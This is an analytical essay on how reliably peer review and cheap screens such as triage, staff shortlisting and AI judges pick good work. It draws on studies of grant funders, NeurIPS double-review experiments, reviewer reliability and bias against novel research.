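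The foundation also had enough money to fund 72 of the 134 applications (54%), and it rejected only 22% without discussion. Most of the 62 applications that eventually failed were still discussed. A funder that supports one application in ten could not expect triage to be as safe if it cut the pool to barely more applications than grants. However, dropping the meetings would have saved about $91,000, or 55% of the evaluation costs, and 31 hours across two calls.

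*‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’* describes an Australian trial of a cheaper process with new panels. Two seven-person panels reviewed shortened versions of proposals that scientists had submitted to the national health research council in 2013, 36 in basic science and 36 in public health. According to Bieri and colleagues, the main study, by Herbert and colleagues, found about 75% agreement with the standard procedure. That is within the 65% to 83% range that Bieri and colleagues cite for two independent panels judging the same applications. However, agreement figures depend on the funding rate. If each procedure funds a fifth of the proposals, chance alone would produce 68% agreement.

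### A cheap screen at the Volkswagen Foundation

In all the schemes described so far, experts or committee members read each application before the funder dropped it. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, uses its own staff for the first cut, which is closer to the cheap screen that tiered review relies on.

*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a trial in which a foundation judged 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences twice. In the usual process, staff cut about half of the proposals, and two panel members reviewed each of the remaining 70. The panel discussed the 42 that had received at least one top grade and chose 11. In the parallel process, 323 applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Each proposal got about ten reviews, and the foundation ranked it by its average score, excluding the highest and lowest. Because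 this ranking includes the proposals that staff cut, its top ten can be used to check the staff's decisions.

| Stage of the usual process | Proposals remaining | How many of the applicants' ten remained | Number expected if this stage had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortlist | 70 | 9 | 5 |
| Panel meeting | 42 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Funded | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |

Each expected number starts from the proposals that survived the previous stage. A random cut would have kept nine or more of the ten less than 1% of the time, so the staff clearly shared some standard with the applicants. The estimated recall is 90%, but with only ten proposals the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The staff and the applicants may also have shared some errors, such as favouring clear writing over a good idea.

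The final funding choices matched much less closely. The panel funded three of the eight favourites that it discussed, barely more than a random draw would have picked. It rejected the other five only after experts had considered them.

The applicants' verdict is itself unreliable. When Butters and colleagues redrew the reviews at random 500 times, an average of only 5.5 of the ten chosen proposals were chosen again. None of the 140 proposals won every time, and about 26% never won. By this measure, the choice of the top ten was about half luck, but a funder could have dropped the weakest quarter at little risk.

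Differences in how strict reviewers were accounted for 20.0% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 8.9%. The rest came from individual reactions to particular proposals and from chance. A single score therefore had a reliability of about 9%, and the average of ten independent scores would have a reliability of about 49% by the standard formula. Removing each proposal's highest and lowest scores raised the proposals' share of the variation to 19.1% and lowered the reviewers' share to 9.2%. This makes the ranking steadier, but it also makes reviewers look more alike whether or not the extreme scores were wrong.

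The applicants spent 1,763 hours reviewing, compared with 279 hours for the usual process, including the staff's shortlisting and the meeting. The staff's shortlisting took little time and seems to have removed few proposals that the applicants wanted. It is much less certain that either process then picked the best proposals.

### How tight the cut can be

NIH's records give a rough idea of what a tighter cut would lose. Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, compared scores before and after discussion for 1,395 applications from early 2009. The preliminary score was the average from three assigned reviewers, and the final score was the average from the whole panel. Scores ranged from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst).

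Preliminary and final scores had a correlation of 0.78. Discussion improved 45% of the scores and worsened 51%, but about 80% of the final scores stayed within the range of the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores. A few scores changed a lot, including one that improved from 2.60 to 1.43. Among applications with preliminary scores worse than 1.75, 13% improved to 1.75 or better, about the best quarter of all applications.

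Suppose the panels had discussed only applications with preliminary scores of 1.75 or better. That would have been about half of those they did discuss, and about a quarter of all applications. The share of eventual winners they would have lost depends on how many grants there were to give:

| Applications that win funding | Winners the tighter cut would have lost |
|---|---|
| Best 12% (final score of 1.45 or better) | about 2% |
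| Best 19% (1.60 or better) | 5–6% |
| Best 25% (1.75 or better) | about 13% |

The first row, for example, is based on the 1% of low-scoring applications that rose to 1.45 or better. They made up about 0.5% of all discussed applications, and 23% of discussed applications finished in that range, so the loss is about 2%. (Martin and colleagues give 2% instead of 1% in their text, which would make the loss about 4%.) The same cut is several times more damaging when the funder can award as many grants as it has applications left to discuss.

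These estimates probably understate the losses. The assigned reviewers opened each discussion by restating their scores and also voted at the end, so the screening scores influenced the final ones. A fresh panel would probably have ranked more of the low-scoring applications highly. The data also exclude the half of applications that the panels had already dropped. Given these limits, discussing only the top third, as NIH now does, appears to lose little if grants go to the best tenth or so, and more if they go to the best quarter.

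Low-scoring applications to European fellowships are also easier to identify than winning ones. In *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*, Heyard, Pina and colleagues (2024) concluded that reviewers' individual scores before the consensus meeting were not useful for predicting which proposals would win. They still recommended using the scores to drop the weakest proposals so that panels could spend longer on the rest.

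A cut is safe when it is far from the funding line relative to the noise in the screen's scores. A funder that supports one application in ten can drop the bottom half using three expert scores per application and lose few that it would have funded, especially if one favourable reviewer can keep an application in. If it keeps only the top 15%, many of its decisions will be between applications that the scores can't separate. It then needs more reviews of those applications, or it could draw lots among them, as the Swiss panels did for eight of the 134.

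AI may be making it harder to reduce the number of proposals with a loose cut. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for the same European fellowships now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. The drop coincided with the spread of language models, but they may not have caused it. A funder could instead drop a fixed share of proposals, as CIHR does, but when most scores bunch together, a cut through the middle separates proposals that reviewers can hardly tell apart.

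## How far expert reviewers disagree

To count a screen's misses, someone has to decide which of the dropped outputs were good. Studies of desk rejection mostly relied on citations, and studies of triage on other experts' verdicts. But experts often disagree about the same work, so the count depends on which experts one asks and how many.

Suppose a screen drops a paper that six in ten qualified experts would accept. Whether the screen made a mistake depends on the reference verdict:

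| Reference verdict | Did the screen wrongly discard the paper? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's opinion | Yes, with a 60% chance | The next expert may disagree |
| The average opinion of many experts | Yes, because most would accept it | It takes many reviews per paper |
| What later proves true or useful | It depends on the result, whatever the experts thought | It may take years to find out |

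### Two committees judging the same papers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report a larger repeat from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Both times the chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random, and each committee normally had at least three reviewers per paper.

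| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 the two committees split on 23% of the papers. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have split on 35%, so kappa is about 0.34. An accepted paper had an even chance of being accepted by a second committee. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, yet agreement stayed about the same. The 2014 sample is small, though, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would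 also accept between 38% and about 64%.

These figures are a useful benchmark for any screen. If we treat one of the 2021 committees as the screen and the other as the reference verdict, the screen has a pass rate of 23% and a recall of 49%, even though it consists of experts writing full reviews. A cheap screen with these seemingly poor figures would be doing as well as a second committee.

Most screens pass more than 23% of what they see. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of about 0.58 in 2021, and if the scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies a recall of 51% at a pass rate of 23%. This is close to the real figure, so the same model can give a rough idea of what looser screens would achieve:

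| Pass rate of the screen | Recall if it judges as well as a second committee | Recall if it knows the average opinion of all qualified reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 51% | 63% |
| 50% | 81% | 92% |
| 70% | 93% | 98% |

The last column describes a screen that makes no errors when judged against average expert opinion. If it sends on half of all papers, it would still appear to discard 8% of the good ones when measured against one committee, because that committee's judgments are noisy. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) similarly argues that low reliability among grant reviewers limits how closely any outside system, including an AI judge, can agree with them. A screen could beat the figures in the last column only by sharing the particular committee's quirks, which would make their errors correlated.

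### What one reviewer's score is worth

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and estimated the reliability of a single reviewer's score at 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores reflects differences between manuscripts. Giving large studies more weight lowers the estimate to 0.23. Larger studies tended to report lower reliability, which Bornmann and colleagues attribute to publication bias, since journals may publish a small study only if it finds high agreement. The 0.34 estimate is therefore probably somewhat too high.

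Grant reviewers agree no better. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual strictness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so most of it came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

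Averaging several reviews helps because individual reactions partly cancel out. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34, three reviewers reach 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61.

| Reviewers per output | r = 0.34 (journals) | r = 0.23 (journals, large studies weighted more) | r = 0.08 (strong grant proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
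| 1 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019). Forscher, Cox and colleagues used 412 scientists' reviews of 48 NIH proposals, about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimate that three reviewers have a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take 12 to reach 0.5, which implies about 0.08 for one. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so they were probably more alike than an ordinary batch.

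The NeurIPS data provide a check on these numbers. The correlation between two committees' average scores estimates the reliability of one committee's average. In 2021 that correlation was 0.575 before any discussion. With three reviewers per committee, solving the formula for a single review gives a reliability of 0.31, close to the pooled journal figure.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half the variation in individual reviewers' 2014 scores, after adjusting for strictness, reflects the paper being reviewed. They regard this as consistent with the 0.55 correlation between that year's committees. But that correlation compares average scores, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three scores should correlate at 0.75 if single scores have a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other's scores, which would make single scores look more reliable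 than those of reviewers working separately.

### More reviewers or more outputs

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, looked at how far funding decisions depended on who sat on the panel. They used the scores that panels of 7 to 13 members had given to 2,705 proposals at Australia's national health research council. They simulated slightly different panels by redrawing each panel's scores at random, with repeats allowed, and checked which proposals stayed above the funding line. Of the 620 funded proposals, 255 stayed above the line every time and the other 365 (59%) sometimes fell below it.

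"Sometimes" is a loose category, because a single loss among all the redraws puts a proposal in it. On the other hand, panel members often rely on the colleagues who present a proposal, so their scores are not independent. Graves and colleagues expect two separate panels to differ more than their simulation shows. They also found that panels of 11 were more consistent than panels of seven or nine. The larger panels cost about 18,500 Australian dollars for each additional decision that the redraws left secure, roughly 3% of the value of an average grant.

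In *Menage a Quoi?*, Snell (2015) recommends five reviewers. Snell took 100 applications for Canadian research fellowships, each with nine independent reviews, and repeatedly drew reviewer groups of different sizes. Beyond about five reviewers, adding one more did little to improve consistency. But this test compares a group with the same group plus one newcomer, whose score counts for less in a larger group. It does not show that a different five reviewers would make the same choices.

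Neither study counts the outputs that go unread because experts are giving others an extra review. Suppose experts have time for 600 reviews and will pick the best 20 outputs from a large batch. They can read 600 outputs once each, or fewer outputs several times. The table gives the average true quality of the 20 they pick, in standard deviations above the batch average. Each value is the result with perfect scores, multiplied by the square root of the reliability from the formula.

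| Reviewers per output | Outputs reviewed | Quality of the 20 chosen if r = 0.34 | Quality of the 20 chosen if r = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 300 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 120 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

For an ordinary batch, two or three reviewers per output work best, but one does nearly as well. Ten do much worse, because the experts then see only 60 outputs and miss most of the best ones. When reviewers can hardly tell the outputs apart, as with the strong grant proposals, the best number rises to about five. The calculation assumes that no one knows which outputs to leave unread. A screen that did better than chance would remove mostly weak outputs, which strengthens the case for giving each remaining output several reviews.

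### Whether low agreement makes expert review worthless

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications, and found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. One of the investigators, quoted in Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), said that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

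Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still reached different verdicts. Slides on the research from NIH (2017) give agreement on a kappa-like scale. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards, but −0.05 between panels.

The chance-level agreement that Pier's team found may reflect their use of strong applications, because a narrow range of quality lowers measured reliability even when the reviewers are just as good. So it may not mean that there is little point in saving experts' time for the best work. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, used real scores from the full range of NIH applications to show that an analysis restricted to a narrow band of quality will often give a reliability estimate of zero. If r is 0.34 across all outputs and one keeps only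 the truly best fifth, the variance in quality falls to about 22% of its former value while the noise stays the same, so reliability falls to about 0.10.

Bunched scores can also make reviewers appear to agree closely. Of the Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the one whose reviewers' scores differed least had the lowest reliability, because nearly all its applications received similar scores. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research scheme, found unusually high agreement, perhaps for a similar reason. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the explanation.

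This defence of experts does not cover a funder that supports one application in ten. Such a funder has to choose among strong applications, so the low figure is the relevant one.

Reviewers seem to agree more about weak work than strong work, although the usual evidence exaggerates the difference. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Much of such a gap comes from base rates. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee rejected 85% of the papers that the first had rejected and accepted 49% of those it had accepted. Random decisions would have given 77% and 23%. Both results are about 34% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so by this measure the committees agreed equally well on rejections and acceptances.

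Comparing different cutoffs gives better evidence that reviewers agree less when picking only the best work. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the committees made 35% fewer split decisions than chance would produce, and the figure would have been the same if the conference had accepted a third of the papers. For the top 3%, which the committees chose for talks and other special attention, split decisions were only 8% fewer than chance would produce. One committee picked 29 such papers and the other 25, with three in common. These counts are small, and the chairs also considered how broadly a paper would appeal, but the result fits the pattern. Snell found that, with five reviewers and funding for 15% of applications, a funder could safely reject the bottom 60% without further review, but no application was certain to be funded.

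Reviewers may also disagree because each has noticed a different real fault. Graves and colleagues cite a test in which reviewers for a medical journal missed two thirds of the errors that researchers had planted. If each reviewer independently catches a third of the errors, three reviewers together catch 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. They might give the paper quite different scores and all be right about the faults they found. In that case an editor should combine their lists of faults, since averaging the scores could bury a serious error that only one of them saw.

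Some of the split decisions at NeurIPS arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. But the chairs rejected only four of the 203 split papers for a fatal flaw. They also showed the senior reviewers responsible for the split papers the other committee's reviews. Of those who replied, 48% said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their decision and 7% thought the other committee was right. Probably a minority of the disagreement arose because the committees found different faults.

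Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in a grant application's field disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The specialists may have known of more problems to argue about, or funders may have sent them the more complex applications.

### Reference verdicts beyond expert opinion

Experts could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers by how many references they contain. Forscher and colleagues may have found a milder real case, in which reviewers agreed most about the applicant's record. Perhaps this was because they could count earlier grants and papers, but those counts may be a poor guide to the new proposal's quality.

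Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers had received seven years after the 2014 conference. The correlation was close to zero (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A weak correlation is to be expected among accepted papers because they cover only the top of the scoring range, and citations have the faults already described. Still, the scores helped to identify papers that few people would cite but did little to rank the rest.

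People may lower the quality of good AI output. In a randomised trial reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the Yale economist Merali assigned each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged about 3.5, people using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, and the best models working alone scored above 6. Merali concludes that participants lowered the quality of the strongest models' work towards their own level.

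However, participants in the trial were doing the tasks with a chatbot's help, not reviewing finished answers. Merali collected the AI-only answers separately, so many participants may never have seen an answer worth 6. They also earned the full bonus at a grade of 5, so they had little reason to aim higher. The result is a reason for caution about asking experts to rewrite AI work during review, but it does not show that they would misjudge finished work.

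Some outputs have a reference verdict that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language, and it gives the same result whoever runs it. Reliability in judging whether such a proof is correct is effectively 1, so one can count a screen's errors exactly. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended and decide whether the theorem is worth knowing.

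Tests show that a program gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to try, but it may fail in others, or be insecure or hard to maintain. Reviewers can disagree about those risks, just as they disagree about a paper's importance. Hesselberg and colleagues found the least disagreement in mathematics and the natural sciences and the most in the humanities, but the gap was only about 13% of the average disagreement. Even the mathematicians were reviewing proposals for future work, and a proof assistant can't check whether a proposal deserves funding.

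## Whether screening loses the most important work

If a few results are worth more than all the others combined, whoever runs a screen needs to know which outputs it loses as well as how many.

### Weighing misses by value

Suppose 1,000 outputs all deserve expert review. Of these, 999 are worth 1 unit each and one is worth 10,000, for a total of 10,999. A screen that discards only the most valuable output classifies 99.9% of them correctly but loses 91% of the total value.

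The *value-weighted miss rate* is the share of the total value that the screen wrongly discards. It can rank screens quite differently from a simple count:

| What the screen wrongly discards | Share of outputs lost | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exceptional output | 0.1% | 91% |
| 100 ordinary outputs | 10% | 0.9% |
| 500 ordinary outputs | 50% | 4.5% |
| 100 outputs chosen at random | 10% | 10% on average |

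The average in the last row is misleading. The random screen loses 0.9% of the value nine times in ten, but one time in ten it drops the exceptional output and loses 92%. A team that tried the random screen once would probably conclude that it was nearly harmless.

The two rates are related by a simple formula:

value-weighted miss rate = miss rate + cov(v, d) / v̄

Here v is an output's value, v̄ is the average value, and d is 1 if the screen wrongly discards the output and 0 if not. The covariance cov(v, d) is positive when the screen tends to discard the more valuable outputs and negative when it tends to keep them. In the table's first row, the miss rate is 0.1%, and the covariance term adds the other 90.8 percentage points. The same formula works for harmful outputs that a screen wrongly clears, with harm in place of value.

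Real research is less lopsided than the example, at least by citations. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, followed 227 funded biomedical projects. A third earned no citations, and the most-cited project earned about three times as many as the next, after adjustment for field and year.

### Noise and bias

A screen may miss a breakthrough because of noise, meaning the luck of who reads it and how they react. It may also be biased against novelty and underrate unfamiliar work. A lottery loses good and great work at the same rate. A noisy screen that does better than chance loses great work less often than good work, because great work is usually further above the cutoff. Bias against novelty can reverse that pattern if the greatest work tends to be the most unfamiliar.

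The earlier triage example shows how differently the two behave. Its cutoff was 4.0, and each reviewer's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Suppose every reviewer also takes half a point off a novel proposal.

| Proposal | Chance of being dropped with 3 reviewers | With 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, true score 4.3 | 23% | 7% |
| Novel, true score 4.3 | 69% | 84% |
| Conventional, true score 4.9 | 1% | under 0.1% |
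| Novel, true score 4.9 | 16% | 2% |

Adding reviewers reduces the noise but not the bias. It makes the wrong decision more certain for the novel proposal at 4.3. The novel proposal at 4.9 benefits from extra reviewers because it clears the cutoff even after the penalty.

To tell noise from bias, a study would ideally have several independent reviews of each output, a measure of novelty that doesn't come from the reviewers, and a record of how valuable both accepted and rejected work turned out to be. Noise would show up as disagreement among reviewers of the same output, and bias as a lower pass rate for novel outputs than for conventional ones that turned out equally valuable. Without knowing how valuable the work turned out to be, we can't tell whether reviewers were unfair to novel work or correctly judged that it would fail. None of the main studies has complete data of all three kinds.

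### Novel proposals and papers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the strongest experiment, which took place at a US medical school. The team helped run a competition for proposals on hormone-related disease, which drew 150 entries of about six pages each. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote them. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

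After adjustment for topic, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposal was estimated to score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64). This estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, but the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the effect, and among the less novel proposals a little more novelty raised the score. Evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, which suggests that they shared a lower opinion of them. The penalty was about the same whether or not a proposal was close to the evaluator's own field, so recruiting reviewers from other fields would probably not have removed it.

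Random assignment is of limited help here, because novelty itself can't be randomly assigned. The estimate also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, those for which Boudreau and colleagues had full information about the author. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth would be about ten. If a few of those ten were weak in ways the adjustments missed, much of the penalty could be deserved. Boudreau and colleagues think their adjustments make this unlikely, but they accept that novel proposals might succeed less often on average. They had no data on which ideas would have worked.

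Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, had data on outcomes, though only for published work. They examined just over a million research articles from 2001 and counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together. In a summary for VoxEU, they report that the most novel 1% of papers in each field had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited after 14 years. Yet the journals that published these papers had impact factors 18% lower than the journals that published comparable papers. Prominent journals may have rejected the novel papers, or their authors may never have submitted to those journals.

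A 40% increase takes a highly novel paper's chance of being a big hit from about 1% to 1.4%. Only about 1% of papers are highly novel, so a screen that dropped all of them would lose only about 1.4% of the big hits. The loss in value could be much larger if novelty matters more among the few papers that change a field, but we can't tell that from a 1% cutoff for big hits.

Highly novel papers were also less likely than other papers to be big hits in the first couple of years, and became more likely to be only from the fourth. An evaluation that counts citations over one or two years will therefore tend to overrate a screen that drops novel work.

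### Evidence against a general bias

Journal records give a much more favourable picture. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used the review files of 27,323 manuscripts sent to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals. It also measured novelty by how unusual the pairings of journals in the references were. The table compares the most novel fifth of manuscripts with the least novel fifth.

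| Decision | Advantage of the most novel fifth, all journals with data | At *Cell* |
|---|---|---|
| Editor sends the paper to reviewers | 5.6 percentage points | 14.5 points |
| Editor accepts it, given equally favourable reviews | 7.0 points | 18.1 points |

Overall, the journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32%. Reviewers showed no clear preference for or against novelty and disagreed no more about novel papers than about others. Editors already favored novel papers when deciding which to send out for review, so this is direct evidence about a screen.

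However, the journals favored papers that were mostly familiar. They accepted the fifth of papers with the most conventional references 19.9 percentage points more often than the fifth with the least conventional, although *Cell* showed the opposite pattern. The papers that did best had a few unusual combinations in an otherwise ordinary reference list. A paper that is unusual throughout may have a harder time getting accepted.

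The sample also omits some papers, which could make journals appear to prefer novelty when they don't. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly took the references from published versions, so they left out rejected papers they could not trace, including about half of those rejected at *Cell*. If journals accepted 19% of both novel and conventional papers, but only 44% of the rejected novel papers could be traced, compared with 57% of the rejected conventional ones, the traceable papers would show acceptance rates of 35% for novel work and 29% for conventional work. That is about the difference they found. There is no sign that the tracing rates differ by this much, but a difference of this size would not be absurd.

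The results from the medical school and the journals could both be right, because a finished paper gives evaluators more evidence than a proposal does. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased evaluators reject surprising ideas in proposals but welcome them once there are results to persuade a sceptic. On this reasoning, a screen for completed proofs or experiments should be less likely to reject novel work than a screen for AI-generated hypotheses. But a quick screen may not examine the results closely, and finished papers would then be assessed much like proposals.

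### What NIH scores predict

In an analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, review panels' scores predicted exceptional success better than ordinary success. Among grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score about 10 percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. One would expect the reverse pattern if panels marked down the boldest work, so the comparison tests for that bias without needing a measure of novelty.

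In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) objected that many of those grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% in a lottery. Among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

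The 58% counts every grant above the median equally, so it is open to the same objection as recall. The scores look more useful when grants are weighted by value. Each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with about 10 more citations, so a grant scored at the 5th percentile averaged almost 100 more citations than one at the 15th. The median grant had about 128. Some of this gap may be spurious, because Fang and colleagues did not adjust for a grant's year, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and higher citation rates. The original analysis compared grants from the same year and still found a clear relationship over the wider range of scores.

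Both analyses suggest that panels can recognise some of the best work among the proposals they like. But the analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so they leave out any brilliant proposals it turned down.

### Rejected Nobel-winning work

The best-known stories of overlooked breakthroughs come from Nobel laureates. *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects accounts from 24 laureates who met resistance from editors or referees to the work that later won them the prize. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy. Both *Nature* and *Science* rejected an early report by Kary Mullis on the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard method of copying DNA.

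These cases show that journals do reject such work, but not how often. More than 500 people had won the science prizes by then, and Campanario drew on what some of them had said in memoirs, lectures and interviews. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many prizewinning papers journals accepted at once. Showing bias would also require the rejection rate for merely good papers, because a journal that rejects most submissions will turn away some future prizewinners by chance, much as three medical journals did with the 14 most-cited papers in their sample. Campanario acknowledges that the collection is not systematic and does not support general conclusions.

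Some of the rejections also had little to do with novelty. *Nature* told Krebs that it had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold the manuscript until there was room. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect. Another journal told Macfarlane Burnet that a paper on antibodies had too little experimental support, and he collected more data.

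The collection could also understate the problem. As the blog Nintil points out, people know about these rejections because the discoveries eventually succeeded. Work that its author abandoned after a rejection would not appear in any laureate's memoirs.

### Second chances

All 16 papers that Campanario lists in a table were published, five of them in the journal that had first resisted them. After *Nature* rejected his citric acid paper, Krebs sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. A value-weighted miss rate for *Nature* alone would overstate the harm of that rejection, because it would count a famous paper as lost when its publication was only slightly delayed.

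Researchers more often abandon rejected proposals. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants gave up on a third to a half of their rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them. Mario Capecchi persisted after NIH turned down his 1980 proposal to test gene targeting in mammalian cells, and by 1984 he had good evidence that the technique worked. When he applied again, the reviewers began their critique with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

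Trying again helps only if the next screen makes different errors. If every journal rejects 60% of great papers and the journals' errors are independent, 22% of great papers remain unpublished after three attempts and 8% after five. Suppose instead that 30% of great papers have some feature that makes every journal reject them, and that chance accounts for the other rejections. Then 36% remain unpublished after three attempts and 31% after five, so further attempts soon stop helping. If authors keep resubmitting to one screen that always gives the same answer, 60% remain unpublished.

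A discarded AI output may have worse prospects than any of these papers. Krebs and Mullis knew what they had found and kept trying. When an AI system produces thousands of outputs in a batch, nobody may believe in a particular one, and a team with a single automated screen has no equivalent of a second journal. But resubmitting an output takes almost no effort, and another run or another laboratory may produce the same result. A proof of a famous conjecture will probably get a second chance because many people are looking for one, but an unexpected observation may not, unless the team keeps its discarded outputs and later has a different person or model screen them.

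### Favouring outputs that divide reviewers

One proposed remedy is to favour work that divides reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that funders usually average reviewers' scores, and argue that novel ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ones. An enthusiastic reviewer may have seen merit that the average hides. But the remedy works only if novel work divides reviewers, and neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found that it did.

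Barnett and colleagues tested whether disagreement among reviewers predicts citations. Of 2,063 applications, they studied the 227 that succeeded, which had a median of ten reviewers each. Projects with better average scores earned more citations. Neither the standard deviation of the scores nor the gap between the highest and lowest was clearly related to citations.

This is weak evidence against the remedy, because the sample of funded applications leaves out most of those the remedy is meant to rescue. Scores ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). An application with nine scores of 3.0 and a lone supporter's 1.0 averages 2.8, which is unlikely to win funding when only 11% of applications succeed. One with nine scores of 1.3 and a lone critic's 3.3 has the same standard deviation but averages 1.5, which gives it a much better chance. In the funded sample, the standard deviation had a correlation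 of 0.80 with the worst score and only 0.05 with the best, so disagreement nearly always meant that somebody disliked the project.

Haining Wang (2026) filled much of this gap in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, using 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations rejected between 2017 and 2024. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal against the rest of the panel. Wang asked which rejected papers a conference should rescue if it had room for 10% more papers than it accepted, and compared several selection rules with a lottery. Wang measured each paper's outcome as its citation percentile after two years among submissions from the same year.

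| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

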